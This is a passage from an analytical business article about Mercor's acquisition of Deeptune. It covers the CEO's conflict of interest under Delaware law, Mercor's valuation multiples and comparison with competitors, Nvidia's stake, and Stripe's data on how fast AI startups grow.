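Foody has given two reasons for his investment. In the post, he says he became "an early investor" because he was impressed by Lupo's technical ambition and conviction that environments would become the bottleneck in AI. But he told Lazarus in July that he had invested with an acquisition already in mind: "It was in a lot of ways the main motivation, actually." Both can be true, but only the second shows that he was already thinking of having Mercor buy a company he would partly own.

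"Early investor" is also an odd description of someone who joined a $43 million round. Foody may have been speaking loosely, or he may have made an earlier investment that the press did not report. Shares from an earlier round would probably have cost him less, so he would have earned more on them when Mercor bought Deeptune.

### Why not build the software, or keep renting it?

Foody's business case is that Mercor's experts write the tasks and verifiers for training environments, and Deeptune supplies the software. He argues that models can now learn almost any task that someone can define and score, so environments to practise in have become the scarce resource. Lazarus wrote in March that major labs were reportedly considering spending more than $1 billion on them.

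The two companies' work overlapped more than this account suggests. Mercor already owned Sepal AI, which made environments, and had its own software, Archipelago, for running agents in them. Foody told Lazarus that Mercor was already the market leader in building environments, which is hard to reconcile with his description of Deeptune as "the missing piece". Deeptune could also have grown into a competitor. It produced tasks and evaluation frameworks as well as software, according to Mascorro and Casado, whose firm led the March round.

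Mascorro and Casado invested in Deeptune because, they wrote, environments turn training data from "a labor problem into an engineering and research problem". That should also have interested Mercor, which made most of its money from the labour. Buying Deeptune gave it some protection if the labs began to spend more on software and less on experts' hours.

Mercor could have built the software itself. At market prices of roughly $20,000 to $300,000 per copied application, 200 copies would cost $4 million to $60 million. Mercor probably paid much more than that for Deeptune. Series A investors often receive about a fifth of the company, and if Deeptune's did, they valued it at roughly $215 million.

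The difference would have to pay for time, people and customers. Deeptune had spent two years on its applications. Mercor was making about $55 million of gross profit a month by June 2026, so it could afford to avoid a long delay. Some of Deeptune's staff had come from leading AI companies. Mascorro and Casado strongly emphasized Lupo's working relationships with researchers at the labs, which Mercor could not have built by hiring programmers. Mercor keeps those relationships only as long as Lupo and his colleagues stay, and the terms meant to retain them are not public.

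Remaining a customer would have been the cheapest choice in the short run. Mercor would have paid only for what it used and could have changed supplier. But Deeptune had only 20 people, which limited how much work it could take on, and it was also selling directly to labs. Someone else could also have bought it. Data-labelling companies were racing to develop their own environments, according to Lazarus's March article, and Mercor would not have wanted to depend on software that one of them owned. A long contract could have guaranteed Mercor enough capacity and cost less than a purchase. It might also have protected Mercor if another company bought Deeptune, provided the contract survived the sale.

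Foody also expects companies outside the AI industry to want a single supplier that builds the environment, provides the experts and judges whether an agent is ready for work. This fits Mercor's plan to depend less on the labs. The drawback for customers is that Mercor would be judging agents trained on its own material.

Mercor had plausible business reasons to buy a company like Deeptune whether or not Foody owned shares in it, but those reasons don't show that Deeptune was the best one available or that the price was right. Mercor also had more to build after the purchase. It said in November that part of its new funding would go towards building simulated settings for agents, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $750 Million Series D Doubles Valuation to $20 Billion* (2026).

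### The conflict of interest

As Mercor's chief executive, Foody had reason to want the lowest possible price for Deeptune, but as a Deeptune shareholder he had reason to want the highest.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Foody paid $1 million in March for 0.5% of Deeptune, and that Mercor bought the whole company in July for $300 million in cash. Foody would receive $1.5 million, a profit of $500,000 in four months. Now suppose Deeptune was worth only $250 million to Mercor. Foody's share of the $50 million overpayment would be $250,000. But he also owns about 21% of Mercor, according to a Forbes estimate reported by EconoTimes, so he would bear about $10.5 million of its loss. Mercor's other shareholders would bear the remaining $39.5 million.

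An executive in this position gains from overpaying only if he owns a larger fraction of the target than of the buyer. The table applies this test to two well-known 2016 purchases and the invented example, treating all three as cash deals.

| Purchase | Executive | Share of target | Share of buyer | Executive's result if the buyer overpays by $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle buys NetSuite | Larry Ellison | About 39% | About 28% | Gains $5.5 million |
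| Tesla buys SolarCity | Elon Musk | About 22% | About 22% | Roughly breaks even |
| Mercor buys Deeptune (invented stake) | Brendan Foody | 0.5% | About 21% | Loses about $10 million |

Foody's incentive to overpay was therefore probably much weaker than Ellison's or Musk's. This is the main defence of the deal, and it holds for any stake an angel investor is likely to have had.

However, this arithmetic is incomplete. A $50 million loss is 0.25% of a $20 billion company, and investors negotiating Mercor's valuation might never have noticed it. The purchase would have turned Foody's Deeptune shares into something of definite value, while his share of Mercor's loss would have stayed on paper. His investment could also have influenced which company Mercor bought, because an executive who has backed one maker of environments and planned for months to buy it may not look closely at the others.

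Paying in shares could have made the purchase much more expensive than the stated price. Investors had valued Mercor at $10 billion in its last completed round, and by 9 July it had an offer at $20 billion. If Mercor had paid for Deeptune with $300 million of its shares at the October price, those shares would have been worth nearly $600 million by November. Foody would still have lost more through Mercor than he gained through Deeptune, but Mercor's other shareholders would have given up almost twice the stated price.

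Foody's remark about his motive raises a further difficulty, because if the investment was a step towards a purchase by Mercor, perhaps Mercor should have made it. Delaware courts do not let an executive take a business opportunity that belongs to the company. In the leading case, *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the president of a sweet manufacturer had acquired the Pepsi-Cola business for himself. Courts ask whether the company could afford the opportunity, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company had an interest in it, and whether taking it put the executive's interests in conflict with the company's. Mercor had raised $350 million five months before Deeptune's round, and environments were in its line of business.

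Foody would have some good defenses. Deeptune sold to the labs directly and may not have wanted Mercor as a shareholder, in which case Mercor never had the opportunity to invest. Mercor's board may have known about Foody's investment and agreed to it. Delaware law also lets a company give up such claims in advance. If a court decided that the opportunity belonged to Mercor, it could order Foody to hand over his profit, which is $500,000 in the invented example.

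Foody can also say he did not hide the investment. Lazarus wrote in July that he had "quietly" helped fund Deeptune, but her March article had named him as an investor. Dina still listed a "conflict-of-interest question" among the things behind Mercor's headline figures. The public learned only in July that Foody had been planning an acquisition, and it is not publicly known whether Mercor's directors knew sooner.

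### How Delaware law treats such a deal

Mercor is probably a Delaware corporation, like most venture-funded American startups. If so, Delaware law governs its directors' duties, even though its offices are in California. Mercor chose Delaware law for its *Expert Referral Program Terms and Conditions*, but this is weak evidence that it is incorporated there, because a company from any state can make that choice in a contract.

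Delaware does not forbid a company to deal with its own executives. Section 144 of its General Corporation Law gives three ways to protect a deal in which a director or officer has an interest, and the company needs only one of them:

- **Approval by directors.** The board, or a committee of it, learns the important facts about the deal, the executive's interest and the executive's part in arranging it. A majority of the disinterested directors then approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has an interest, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal.
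- **Approval by shareholders.** Most of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders favour the deal, and those shareholders know the relevant facts and are free to refuse.
- **Fairness.** The deal as a whole benefits the company, taking into account how the executive behaved and whether the terms are comparable to those a stranger would have offered.

Delaware strengthened this protection in March 2025. Under the old section 144, approval by disinterested directors or shareholders meant only that a court could not cancel a deal solely because of the conflict. Judges could still examine the deal's fairness under rules from earlier cases. Under the new version, if a deal meets one of the three tests, a court cannot block it, undo it or award damages against a director or officer because of the conflict. Supporters said the change made the law more predictable, while critics said it made it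 too hard for shareholders to challenge insiders.

The new law also says a director is "disinterested" only if they are not a party to the deal and have no material interest in it. A material interest is a benefit that could reasonably be expected to impair the director's judgment. A profit of $500,000 might not be material to someone whose shares in Mercor were worth about $2 billion. But if Foody signed the purchase agreement as one of the sellers, he would be a party to the deal no matter how little he received.

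A director with no money in Deeptune could still fail the test because of a close relationship with Foody. That could matter for Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, who have known him since school, were on a debate team with him and founded Mercor with him. Those ties don't automatically disqualify them, but a careful board would have relied on directors with fewer ties to Foody.

The founders each own 21% of Mercor, or about 63% together. No voting agreement among them is public, but if they have agreed to vote together, a court could treat them as a "control group", and the requirements would be stricter. Either a committee of disinterested directors would need the power to negotiate and reject the purchase, or the terms put to shareholders would have to make the deal conditional on a vote of the disinterested ones. Fairness would still be a third way to meet the requirements.

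When courts do examine such a deal, they look at how it was negotiated and whether the price was fair. Shareholders sued over both 2016 purchases and lost. Ellison stayed out of Oracle's negotiations, which a committee of independent directors ran. Musk took a larger part in Tesla's purchase than the judge thought he should have, but the judge found the price fair. Mercor could easily have followed Oracle's example by having Foody disclose his stake and leave the negotiation and the vote to others. It is not publicly known whether he did, and no shareholder is known to have sued.

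### What Foody could learn as an investor

Investors can usually ask about a startup's revenue, customers and plans before they invest, and the answers would help a later buyer. Foody would also have learned the price Andreessen Horowitz was willing to pay, which is a useful starting point for an offer.

Foody may have learned less after the round closed. Venture agreements usually entitle only larger investors to regular financial reports, and many exclude competitors. A small angel investor often gets only occasional updates. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some company records for a proper purpose, such as valuing their shares, but startups often ask investors to waive that right. Neither company has said what information he received.

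As a customer, Mercor already knew Deeptune's product and prices. Anything Foody learned as an investor would have added to this and made Mercor less likely to overpay. Rival bidders would have been at a disadvantage, and perhaps so would Deeptune's other shareholders, who were selling to a buyer that knew the company unusually well. Those shareholders had some protection, though, because they included Andreessen Horowitz and a large law firm acted for Deeptune.

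### Deeptune's other customers

Any other company that bought from Deeptune now has to buy from Mercor, which might worry some customers. Meta's investment in Scale AI had already caused the same kind of worry and driven customers away from Scale. Mercor benefited when one of them, OpenAI, turned to it for specialised data (Claims Journal, 2025).

The labs have less reason to worry this time, because Mercor, unlike Meta, does not train models that compete with OpenAI's. A lab might still dislike having one supplier hold its tasks, its scoring rules and the software they run in, especially after the March data breach. If it had been using Deeptune's software with tasks from Mercor's competitor Surge AI, it also would not want Mercor to see those tasks.

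A rival such as Surge, Handshake AI or Micro1 would be in a worse position if it had bought software from Deeptune, as Mercor did. Its orders would show Mercor which applications the rival's customers cared about. It would also rely on a competitor for updates, and Mercor could raise the price or stop selling. The rival could ask for a separate team and strict confidentiality, but finding another supplier or building its own copies would probably be safer.

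It is not known whether any of Mercor's rivals was a Deeptune customer. Deeptune said only that it built environments for leading AI labs, and Mercor is the only customer known by name, so the sale may have affected few direct competitors. No customer has publicly said it left because of the purchase.

### What is not public

Four facts would settle most of the doubts about the deal:

- **Foody's stake in Deeptune.** If the March investors received about a fifth of the company between them, and Andreessen Horowitz took most of that as lead investor, Foody's part of the round was probably no more than one or two percent. Any earlier investment would add to it.
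- **The price.** A lead investor can often block a sale, and Andreessen Horowitz had little reason to accept a loss after sixteen weeks. Mercor therefore probably paid more than the March valuation, which is also undisclosed. If that valuation was anywhere near $215 million, the companies would generally have had to notify the US antitrust authorities and wait up to 30 days, since the threshold in 2026 was about $134 million. Unless they had filed in June or earlier, Foody's "will acquire" was then more accurate than the reports that the deal had closed.
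- **The form of payment.** A cash price of $300 million would have been equal to most of what Mercor raised in October 2025. Mercor may well have paid partly in shares, and the value it put on them would then matter as much as the stated price.
- **Who approved the deal.** Neither company has said whether Foody took part in the negotiations or the vote, which directors approved the purchase, or what he told them about his investment. Mercor's venture investors may also have had a contractual right to approve deals that benefit its executives.

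## How did Mercor reach a $20 billion valuation, and what does the price assume?

Investors valued Mercor at $250 million in September 2024 and at $20 billion in November 2026. The latest price is just under seven times the company's October run rate and about 20 times its gross profit at that pace. For a buyer at $20 billion to earn 20% a year until 2030, Mercor's sales would have to grow by between 25% and 80% a year, depending on its margin and on what kind of company investors think it is by then.

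### The funding rounds

| Round | Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | September 2024 | About $30 million | $250 million | Benchmark |
| Series B | February 2025 | $100 million | $2 billion | Felicis |
| Series C | October 2025 | $350 million | $10 billion | Felicis |
| Series D | November 2026 | $750 million, including employees' shares | $20 billion | None named |

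SiliconANGLE's *Investors offered to fund AI data startup Mercor at $10B valuation* (2025) covered a TechCrunch report that investors had offered to arrange a $100 million round at that valuation. Foody denied that Mercor was discussing the round with them. Seven weeks later, Mercor closed its Series C, raising $350 million at a $10 billion valuation.

The Series D followed much the same course, but more slowly. When talks at a $20 billion valuation became public in July 2026, Dina cautioned that a deal might not close. Mercor missed its target of raising $500 million by the end of July, and in mid-August The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor* reported that Nvidia might join the round at the same valuation. Mercor has not explained why the round took until November. Investors had more to check than in 2025, including the data breach and the lawsuits that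 followed it, and a larger round with more participants takes longer to arrange.

Of the 13 investors Foody named, Benchmark, Felicis and General Catalyst had invested before. New investors included Nvidia, Salesforce, Zoom, Sapphire Ventures and funds managed by affiliates of Apollo, a large asset manager. Riley pointed out that Mercor did not name a lead investor. The lead normally negotiates the price and examines the company most closely, so outsiders cannot tell who set the $20 billion valuation, though the most likely candidate is whoever wrote the July term sheet.

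### How much of the money reached Mercor?

Some of the $750 million went to employees who sold shares in a tender, but Mercor has not disclosed how much. Investors' money goes to the company only when they buy new shares, which also slightly reduces every existing owner's percentage.

Mercor may have raised the $500 million it first wanted and added a $250 million tender. This would explain why the round grew by half, but it is a guess. Two of the investors, G Squared and StepStone, often buy existing shares from employees and early backers, which fits a tender of some size. If Mercor did receive $500 million, that equals about six months of gross profit at October's pace, so the company probably did not need the round to pay its bills.

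Mercor also did not specify in its announcement whether the $20 billion includes the new money ("post-money") or excludes it ("pre-money"). 茄子 described the terms under discussion in July as post-money. The difference is at most $750 million, or about 4%, and hardly affects the comparisons below.

Investors calculate such a valuation by applying the price of the newest shares to every share in the company, although the newest shares usually carry extra rights. The most common is the right to get the original investment back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Suppose the Series D investors hold 3.75% of Mercor with this right, and another company later buys Mercor for $5 billion. They could claim their full $750 million investment instead of $188 million, which is 3.75% of the sale price. This protection makes their shares worth more than an employee's ordinary shares, so $20 billion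 somewhat overstates the value of the whole company. Mercor has not published the Series D terms.

The same caution applies to the founders' fortunes. Forbes estimates that each founder owns 21% of Mercor, a stake worth $4.2 billion after the round, according to EconoTimes. Ramesh (2026), in *Indian American Mercor founders see fortunes double to $4.2 billion*, gives the same stake for Hiremath and Midha. A year earlier, the estimate was 22%, worth $2.2 billion. The fall of about one percentage point is consistent with Mercor issuing several hundred million dollars of new shares in the round, and perhaps some more to pay for Deeptune. Nearly all of this wealth is on paper unless the founders sold shares in the tender, and Mercor has not said whether they did.

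### Why the price doubled while the multiples fell

The table divides Mercor's valuation by its run rate and by its gross profit. The gross profit multiple is the better measure for a company that passes most of its revenue on to experts. Gross profit is calculated from Mercor's gross margins of 27% for 2025 and 33% for the second quarter of 2026, on the assumption that the margin was still 33% in October.

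| Date | Valuation | Gross run rate | Multiple of run rate | Gross profit at that pace | Multiple of gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $2 billion | $75 million | 27 | $20 million | 99 |
| October 2025 | $10 billion | $500 million | 20 | $135 million | 74 |
| June 2026 | $20 billion (in talks) | $2 billion | 10 | $660 million | 30 |
| October 2026 | $20 billion | $3 billion | 6.7 | $990 million | 20 |

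Between October 2025 and October 2026, Mercor's revenue run rate rose sixfold while its valuation as a multiple of that run rate fell by two-thirds, so the valuation doubled.

The multiple fell because investors pay for the sales they expect, and they could no longer expect growth like that of 2025. Investors who bought shares in October 2025 paid 20 times the run rate at the time. Mercor's run rate then grew sixfold in a year, so the price they had paid was only 3.3 times the new run rate. For investors who bought in November 2026 to do equally well by late 2027, the run rate would have to double to $6 billion.

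All of these multiples would be higher if they used revenue that Mercor had already earned. Its gross revenue in the 12 months to June 2026 was roughly $910 million, and the July valuation is 22 times that. The valuation is about ten times the likely total for 2026, which is just under $2 billion.

It is also odd that the price stayed at $20 billion from July to November while monthly sales rose by half. At July's multiple of ten, Mercor would have been worth $30 billion when the round closed, so any investor who had committed in July got a bargain by that measure. The simplest explanation is that investors agreed on the price in the summer and the paperwork took until autumn. They may also have doubted that October's sales would last, or become more careful after AI shares fell in early October on the news about OpenAI's revenue. Mercor evidently could not, or did not try to, get new investors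 to pay for four months of growth.

### How the price compares with competitors'

Prices for Mercor's competitors are mostly older and come from very different kinds of deals. The figures for Scale AI and Turing are from Contrary Research, except for Scale's 2024 valuation, which is from PYMNTS's *Nvidia Weighs Investment in Round Valuing Mercor at $20 Billion* (2026). The table uses a calendar year's revenue where possible, because using a fast-growing company's run rate makes its multiple look lower.

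| Company and deal | Valuation | Revenue used | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, 2024 funding round | $14 billion | $870 million in 2024 | 16 |
| Scale AI, Meta's investment in June 2025 | $29 billion | $870 million in 2024 | 34 |
| Turing, March 2025 | $2.2 billion | About $300 million run rate | 7 |
| Mercor, October 2025 | $10 billion | About $361 million in 2025 | 28 |
| Mercor, November 2026 | $20 billion | Just under $2 billion in 2026 (estimate) | 10 |

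Meta's deal with Scale is a poor guide to what a data supplier is worth. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, but part of that was presumably for Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta to run its superintelligence lab. Scale then lost OpenAI and Google as customers within weeks, which made the valuation even less reliable as a benchmark.

Turing's business is closer to Mercor's. It began by placing software developers and moved into AI training when OpenAI hired it to help train models to write code. Turing was valued at seven times its revenue run rate, almost the same multiple as Mercor's in November 2026. Mercor was ten times Turing's size by then and still growing quickly, which would normally justify a higher multiple. But Turing's valuation dates from before the rush to buy expert data, and it is unclear whether its revenue includes everything customers pay.

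Surge AI would be the best comparison, since it sells much the same service to the same labs and had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024. But it grew without outside investors, according to Contrary Research, so no funding round had set a price for it. According to press reports in mid-2025, Surge was seeking money at a valuation of more than $15 billion, at least 12 times its 2024 revenue, but an asking price is weaker evidence than a completed sale. Handshake's last known valuation, $3.5 billion, doesn't help because it dates from January 2022, three years before the company began selling AI training data.

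Investors were still paying high prices for smaller suppliers in 2026. Snorkel AI, another provider of training data, raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). A Chinese supplier got a $1 billion valuation, 33 times its $30 million in orders (Osawa, *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*). Mercor looks cheap by comparison at 10 times its revenue run rate, but that may only mean that the whole field is expensive.

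The stock market has been much less generous to companies that match freelancers with clients. At the end of 2024, Upwork's shares were worth about $2.2 billion in total, or nearly three times its reported revenue. That revenue consists mostly of fees, so a fair comparison with Mercor has to use either customers' total spending or gross profit:

| Measure | Upwork, end of 2024 | Mercor, November 2026 |
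|---|---|---|
| Valuation divided by customers' total spending | About 0.6 | 6.7 |
| Valuation divided by gross profit | About 4 | 20 |

Investors valued Mercor at about five times as much per dollar of gross profit as Upwork. Mercor's faster growth explains much of the gap. Its monthly sales rose sixfold in a year, while Upwork's revenue grew by about 12% in 2024 and its clients' total spending did not grow. If Mercor's growth slows to Upwork's pace, investors will have little reason to pay that premium.

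### Nvidia as customer and investor

Nvidia was a Mercor customer for at least 14 months before it invested. It buys data to develop Nemotron, its family of open models, and according to PYMNTS, Mercor earned tens of millions of dollars from Nvidia in one quarter. If that was $30 million in the second quarter of 2026, Nvidia provided about 7% of Mercor's revenue that quarter.

Nvidia's investment is good evidence that Mercor's work is useful. Nvidia has used Mercor's data and also buys from Turing and Scale, so it can compare them in a way that a venture capital firm cannot. The investment is weak evidence that Mercor is worth $20 billion. Nvidia had also invested in Scale's 2024 round, which suggests that it likes to back its data suppliers generally. It also profits whenever AI companies train more models, because they need more chips, so it could reasonably accept a price that would be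 too high for an investor with nothing else to gain.

Nvidia is unlikely to use its orders to push up the value of its own shares in Mercor, because the gain would be much smaller than the cost. Suppose it invested $100 million for 0.5% of the company and then bought an extra $40 million of data a year that it did not need. At 6.7 times revenue, the orders might add $270 million to Mercor's valuation, but Nvidia's share of the increase would be about $1.3 million.

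A more realistic worry is the money that reaches Mercor through its other customers. The Next Web's *Nvidia is pulling Wall Street into the AI buildout* describes "circular financing", in which a supplier funds a buyer that then spends the money with the supplier. Critics say the practice can inflate demand and valuations across an industry. Nvidia does this on a large scale, and some of the companies it supports also buy from Mercor. Palazzolo's *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI* reports that Nvidia put $800 million into a $2 billion round for Reflection AI, one of the newer labs on Mercor's customer list. Nvidia has also discussed financing around $350 billion of chip purchases by OpenAI, one of Mercor's largest customers.

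Nvidia makes these deals to sell chips, and there is no sign that it sets any of the money aside for Mercor. Still, a young lab with $2 billion from investors can order far more expert data than it could afford from its own sales. Mercor's revenue figures do not show whether a lab pays for data with earnings from its models or with its most recent funding round. The difference would matter in a downturn, when labs would have less to spend and investors would pay a lower multiple for Mercor's remaining revenue. OpenAI has tens of billions of dollars a year in sales, so the problem is probably greatest among the newer labs, whose share of Mercor's revenue is not public.

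Nvidia's stake in Mercor is unlikely to drive other labs away the way Meta's stake in Scale did. Even if Nvidia had bought every share in the round, it would own less than 4% of Mercor, compared with Meta's 49% of Scale.

### What growth and margin would justify the price?

An investor who wants a 20% annual return on a $20 billion company needs it to be worth about $41 billion after four years, assuming it issues no new shares. The revenue Mercor would need by late 2030 to be worth that much depends on its gross margin and the multiple investors pay then.

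The table uses two margins, the 33% of the second quarter and the 56% that Mercor forecasts for 2030, according to 茄子. It also uses two multiples of gross profit, ten and four. A software company that sells for seven or eight times revenue and keeps 75% of that revenue after direct costs is valued at roughly ten times gross profit. Upwork's shares sold for four times gross profit.

| Gross margin in 2030 | Multiple of gross profit | Gross run rate needed | Growth per year from $3 billion |
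|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 10 | $7.4 billion | 25% |
| 33% | 10 | $12.6 billion | 43% |
| 56% | 4 | $18.5 billion | 58% |
| 33% | 4 | $31.4 billion | 80% |

Critics of the price can point to the bottom two rows, because Mercor supplies people's time and the stock market values such companies much nearer to four times gross profit than ten. On that view, Mercor would have to grow at least sixfold in four years, even if it met its ambitious margin forecast. Contrary Research cites a forecast that the entire data-labelling industry will be worth $17.1 billion in 2030, less than Mercor alone would need in either case. That forecast is probably too low, since Mercor's present run rate is already close to four-fifths of the industry's estimated size in 2024, and Contrary Research warns that such figures may undercount expert work. But Mercor would still need customers for $18 billion or more in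 sales, and 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from AI labs.

The price also leaves little room for a bad year. Suppose a couple of large projects ended and Mercor's run rate fell back to $2 billion. Even at ten times gross profit, a higher multiple than most staffing companies get, Mercor would be worth $6.6 billion at today's margin, and buyers in the November round would have lost two-thirds of their investment on paper.

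The case that the price is fair starts with Mercor's current earnings. At October's pace, subtracting the earlier rough estimates for salaries and inference from gross profit leaves $510 million to $670 million a year, before other overheads and tax. The valuation is 30 to 39 times that amount. Established companies with much slower growth sometimes sell for as high a multiple, and many AI startups at this valuation make no profit.

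Mercor has also outgrown expectations before. When investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025, Contrary Research warned that the price depended on continued very fast growth and on expansion beyond the labs. Mercor kept growing fast and its valuation doubled in a year, though there was little sign of that expansion. There is now slightly more evidence of it. Foody wrote on X in November that the number of customers had more than doubled to over 100, although he did not give the new customers' share of revenue. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, which had just invested in Mercor and so had an interest in promoting it, told the press that he expects companies outside the labs to become important buyers as open models improve, and that Mercor has built "something hard to replicate".

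If Mercor's margin stays at 33% and investors pay ten times gross profit, the company needs to grow 43% a year to justify its $20 billion valuation. That makes the valuation defensible, since sales rose by 50% between June and October alone and 43% a year would be a sharp slowdown. The valuation becomes hard to defend if investors come to see Mercor as a staffing company, because it would then need to grow 58% to 80% a year for four years, which is a lot to ask of any business this size. That shift is most likely if the labs' orders prove irregular and the margin stops rising.

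## Do AI startups grow faster than software companies did?

Data from Stripe, which processes online payments for most of the best-known AI companies, suggest that AI startups grow faster. In the year to early November 2026, payments to AI businesses on Stripe rose by 103% overall and by 41% for the median business. Payments to other software businesses rose by 33% and 15%, respectively. Mercor has grown much faster than these rates, but Foody's claim to the fastest growth ever depends on the starting point, and a direct competitor grew faster over part of the same revenue range.

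### The typical AI company and the largest ones

The best evidence comes from two weekly indices that Stripe started publishing in autumn 2026. One covers AI businesses. The other covers companies outside AI that sell software over the internet, usually by subscription, which the industry calls software as a service (SaaS). Tedeschi (2026), in *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, gives the growth of both over the 52 weeks to 8 November:

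| | Overall | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI businesses | 103% | 41% |
| SaaS businesses outside AI | 33% | 15% |

The AI index covers nearly 20,000 businesses whose main product depends on AI, so a shop that adds a chatbot to its website does not qualify. The SaaS index is larger, at about 72,000 businesses a week, according to Tedeschi (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse was more like a RenaiSaaS*. Its 33% growth rate is high by recent standards. Investors wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of software companies in early 2026 because they feared competition from AI, but the companies' sales growth sped up.

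Stripe calls its method "same-business", meaning that it tries to measure the growth of the businesses themselves and not of Stripe's customer list. Suppose one business takes $100 in the first week and $110 in the second, when a new business also appears and takes $10. Total payments rise by 20%. Stripe calculates growth once for the businesses present in the first week, which gives 10%, and once for those present in the second, which gives 20%. It then takes the geometric mean:

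√(1.10 × 1.20) ≈ 1.15

The index therefore rises by about 15%. New arrivals add to it, but less than they add to the plain total. A business that leaves lowers it in a similar way. No business can count for more than 5% of the payments in any week, so the growth of a very large company such as OpenAI cannot dominate the result.

Stripe calculates the median by taking the middle business's growth each week and compounding it over a year. Typical weekly growth of about 0.66% compounds to 41%. The middle business changes from week to week, so this does not mean that half of all AI businesses grew by more than 41%. The median also includes only businesses that took payments in both of the weeks being compared. Startups that fail drop out, so 41% is somewhat too high for a typical new company.

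Growth in payments to AI businesses slowed to an annual pace of about 80% over the 13 weeks to 8 November, down from 140% a few months earlier. Tedeschi also gives a pace of 108% for the latest 26 weeks. These rates imply that the 140% pace ran from early May to early August, and that the pace in the half-year before that was about 98%, still faster than in the autumn. Growth at the median business held steady throughout 2026, so the slowdown probably came from larger ones. Some of it could also reflect fewer businesses arriving or more leaving, as reader Henry Zhang pointed out under the post.

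The two indices cover the same weeks and use the same method, so comparing them is fairer than most comparisons, but the companies are not matched by age. Tedeschi found that SaaS businesses grew particularly fast if they had made their first sale on Stripe less than a year earlier. AI businesses are probably younger on average, which may explain some of their lead.

### Stripe's figures for new and leading companies

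Several of Stripe's more widely quoted numbers, published earlier in the year, cover new businesses of every kind, not just AI companies. Stripe reported in its February 2026 annual letter that businesses that joined in 2025 grew about 50% faster than those that joined in 2024, and that twice as many reached $10 million in ARR within three months of launch.

TechCrunch noted in *More startups are hitting $10M ARR in 3 months than ever before* that Stripe did not reveal how many startups had done so. The number could have doubled from 10 to 20 or from 500 to 1,000. More companies also joined Stripe in 2025 than in any earlier year. If the number joining grew by 30%, for example, a new company's chance of reaching $10 million in ARR within three months rose by 54% rather than 100%. A three-month-old company also has no annual subscribers who have had to decide whether to renew.

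Among startups that incorporated through Atlas, Stripe's service for setting up a company, the median one from 2025 earned 39% more in its first six months than the median one from 2024, according to Carey's *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025*. The gain was 18% at the 10th percentile and 52% at the 90th. About 42% of the founders said they were building AI startups, so these figures are again for startups in general.

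Carey argues that founders are finding customers faster. It may also have helped that Atlas began letting founders take payments as soon as they incorporated, starting in January 2025. Before then, some founders abroad had waited up to five months for a tax number. If the six months are counted from incorporation, startups that make their first sale earlier have more of that time to earn revenue.

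At Stripe's spring conference, Maia Josebachvili, the company's chief revenue officer for AI, said that the top AI companies grew by 120% in 2025 and by 175% so far in 2026, according to the transcript of *Inside the AI economy* (2026). She described the second figure as "nearly tripling in one year", so it seems to be a yearly rate rather than growth since January. She did not say how many companies count as "top" or how Stripe chose them. If Stripe picked the largest AI companies of 2026 and then looked back at their growth, its choice favored companies that had grown quickly.

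| Figures | Businesses covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annual letter, February 2026 | All new businesses on Stripe | 2025 group grew about 50% faster than the 2024 group |
| Atlas review of 2025 | All startups incorporated through Atlas | Median first six months' revenue up 39% |
| Conference talk, spring 2026 | "Top" AI companies, number undisclosed | Growth of 120%, then 175% |
| AI index, November 2026 | Nearly 20,000 AI businesses | Growth of 103% overall, 41% at the median |

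Josebachvili also told the conference that growth was accelerating. That was a fair description of the spring and summer, but the index shows that growth was no longer accelerating by November.

### Months to a revenue milestone

Stripe has also twice compared how long AI and SaaS companies took to reach a given size. The first comparison, from 2024, measured the time from a company's first sale to $1 million of annualised revenue, as Wing VC's *AI growing faster than SaaS* explains. Stripe (2025) published the second in its annual letter that February.

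The most recent one comes from an April 2026 interview with Emily Glassberg Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI. The episode notes to Every's *How Stripe Is Building for an Agent-native World* (2026) give only a ratio, with AI companies scaling three times faster than the top SaaS companies of 2018. The figures in months are less certain because they come from *Stripe Sees AI Firms Scale 3x Faster Amid Compute Theft Fraud*, a machine-written summary of the interview.

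| Published | Annualised revenue | Leading AI companies | Leading SaaS companies of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1 million | 11 months | 15 months |
| February 2025 | $5 million | 24 months | 37 months |
| April 2026 | $30 million | 18 months | About 54 months, if the ratio is exact |

The figures in the AI column cannot all describe the same group of companies, because the time given for reaching $30 million is six months shorter than the time given for reaching $5 million. The leading AI companies of 2026 may have grown much faster than those of 2024, or Stripe may have measured from a different starting point.

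Accounts of the 2024 comparison also disagree about which companies it included. Indie Hackers describes the AI group as the 100 private companies with the highest revenue on Stripe at the end of July 2024, while Wing VC calls them the 100 fastest-growing. If Wing VC is right, the comparison would be nearly circular, because the AI companies were chosen for growing fast. The SaaS group consisted of "promising" startups from July 2018, a looser criterion than either. Stripe's 2025 letter defines its groups more clearly, using the top 100 companies by revenue for both.

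Even that choice leaves out every company that failed or stayed small, so the medians can't be used to estimate a new startup's chances. There may also be far more AI startups than there were software startups. The best 100 of 10,000 companies will usually have grown faster than the best 100 of 2,000, even if the average company grew equally fast in both groups.

Comparing young AI companies with older SaaS companies also biases the result. Suppose that in both eras equal numbers of companies take one, two, three, four and five years to reach $30 million. The old SaaS companies have all had time to reach it, so their median would be three years. Three years after the AI companies started, only the fastest three groups would have reached it, so the median would be two years. Many of Stripe's leading AI companies are young, so this probably explains some of their lead.

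US consumer prices also rose by about 25% between July 2018 and July 2024, so an AI company needed $1.25 million to match a SaaS company's $1 million. At 10% growth a month, growing from $1 million to $1.25 million would take more than two months, over half of the AI company's four-month lead.

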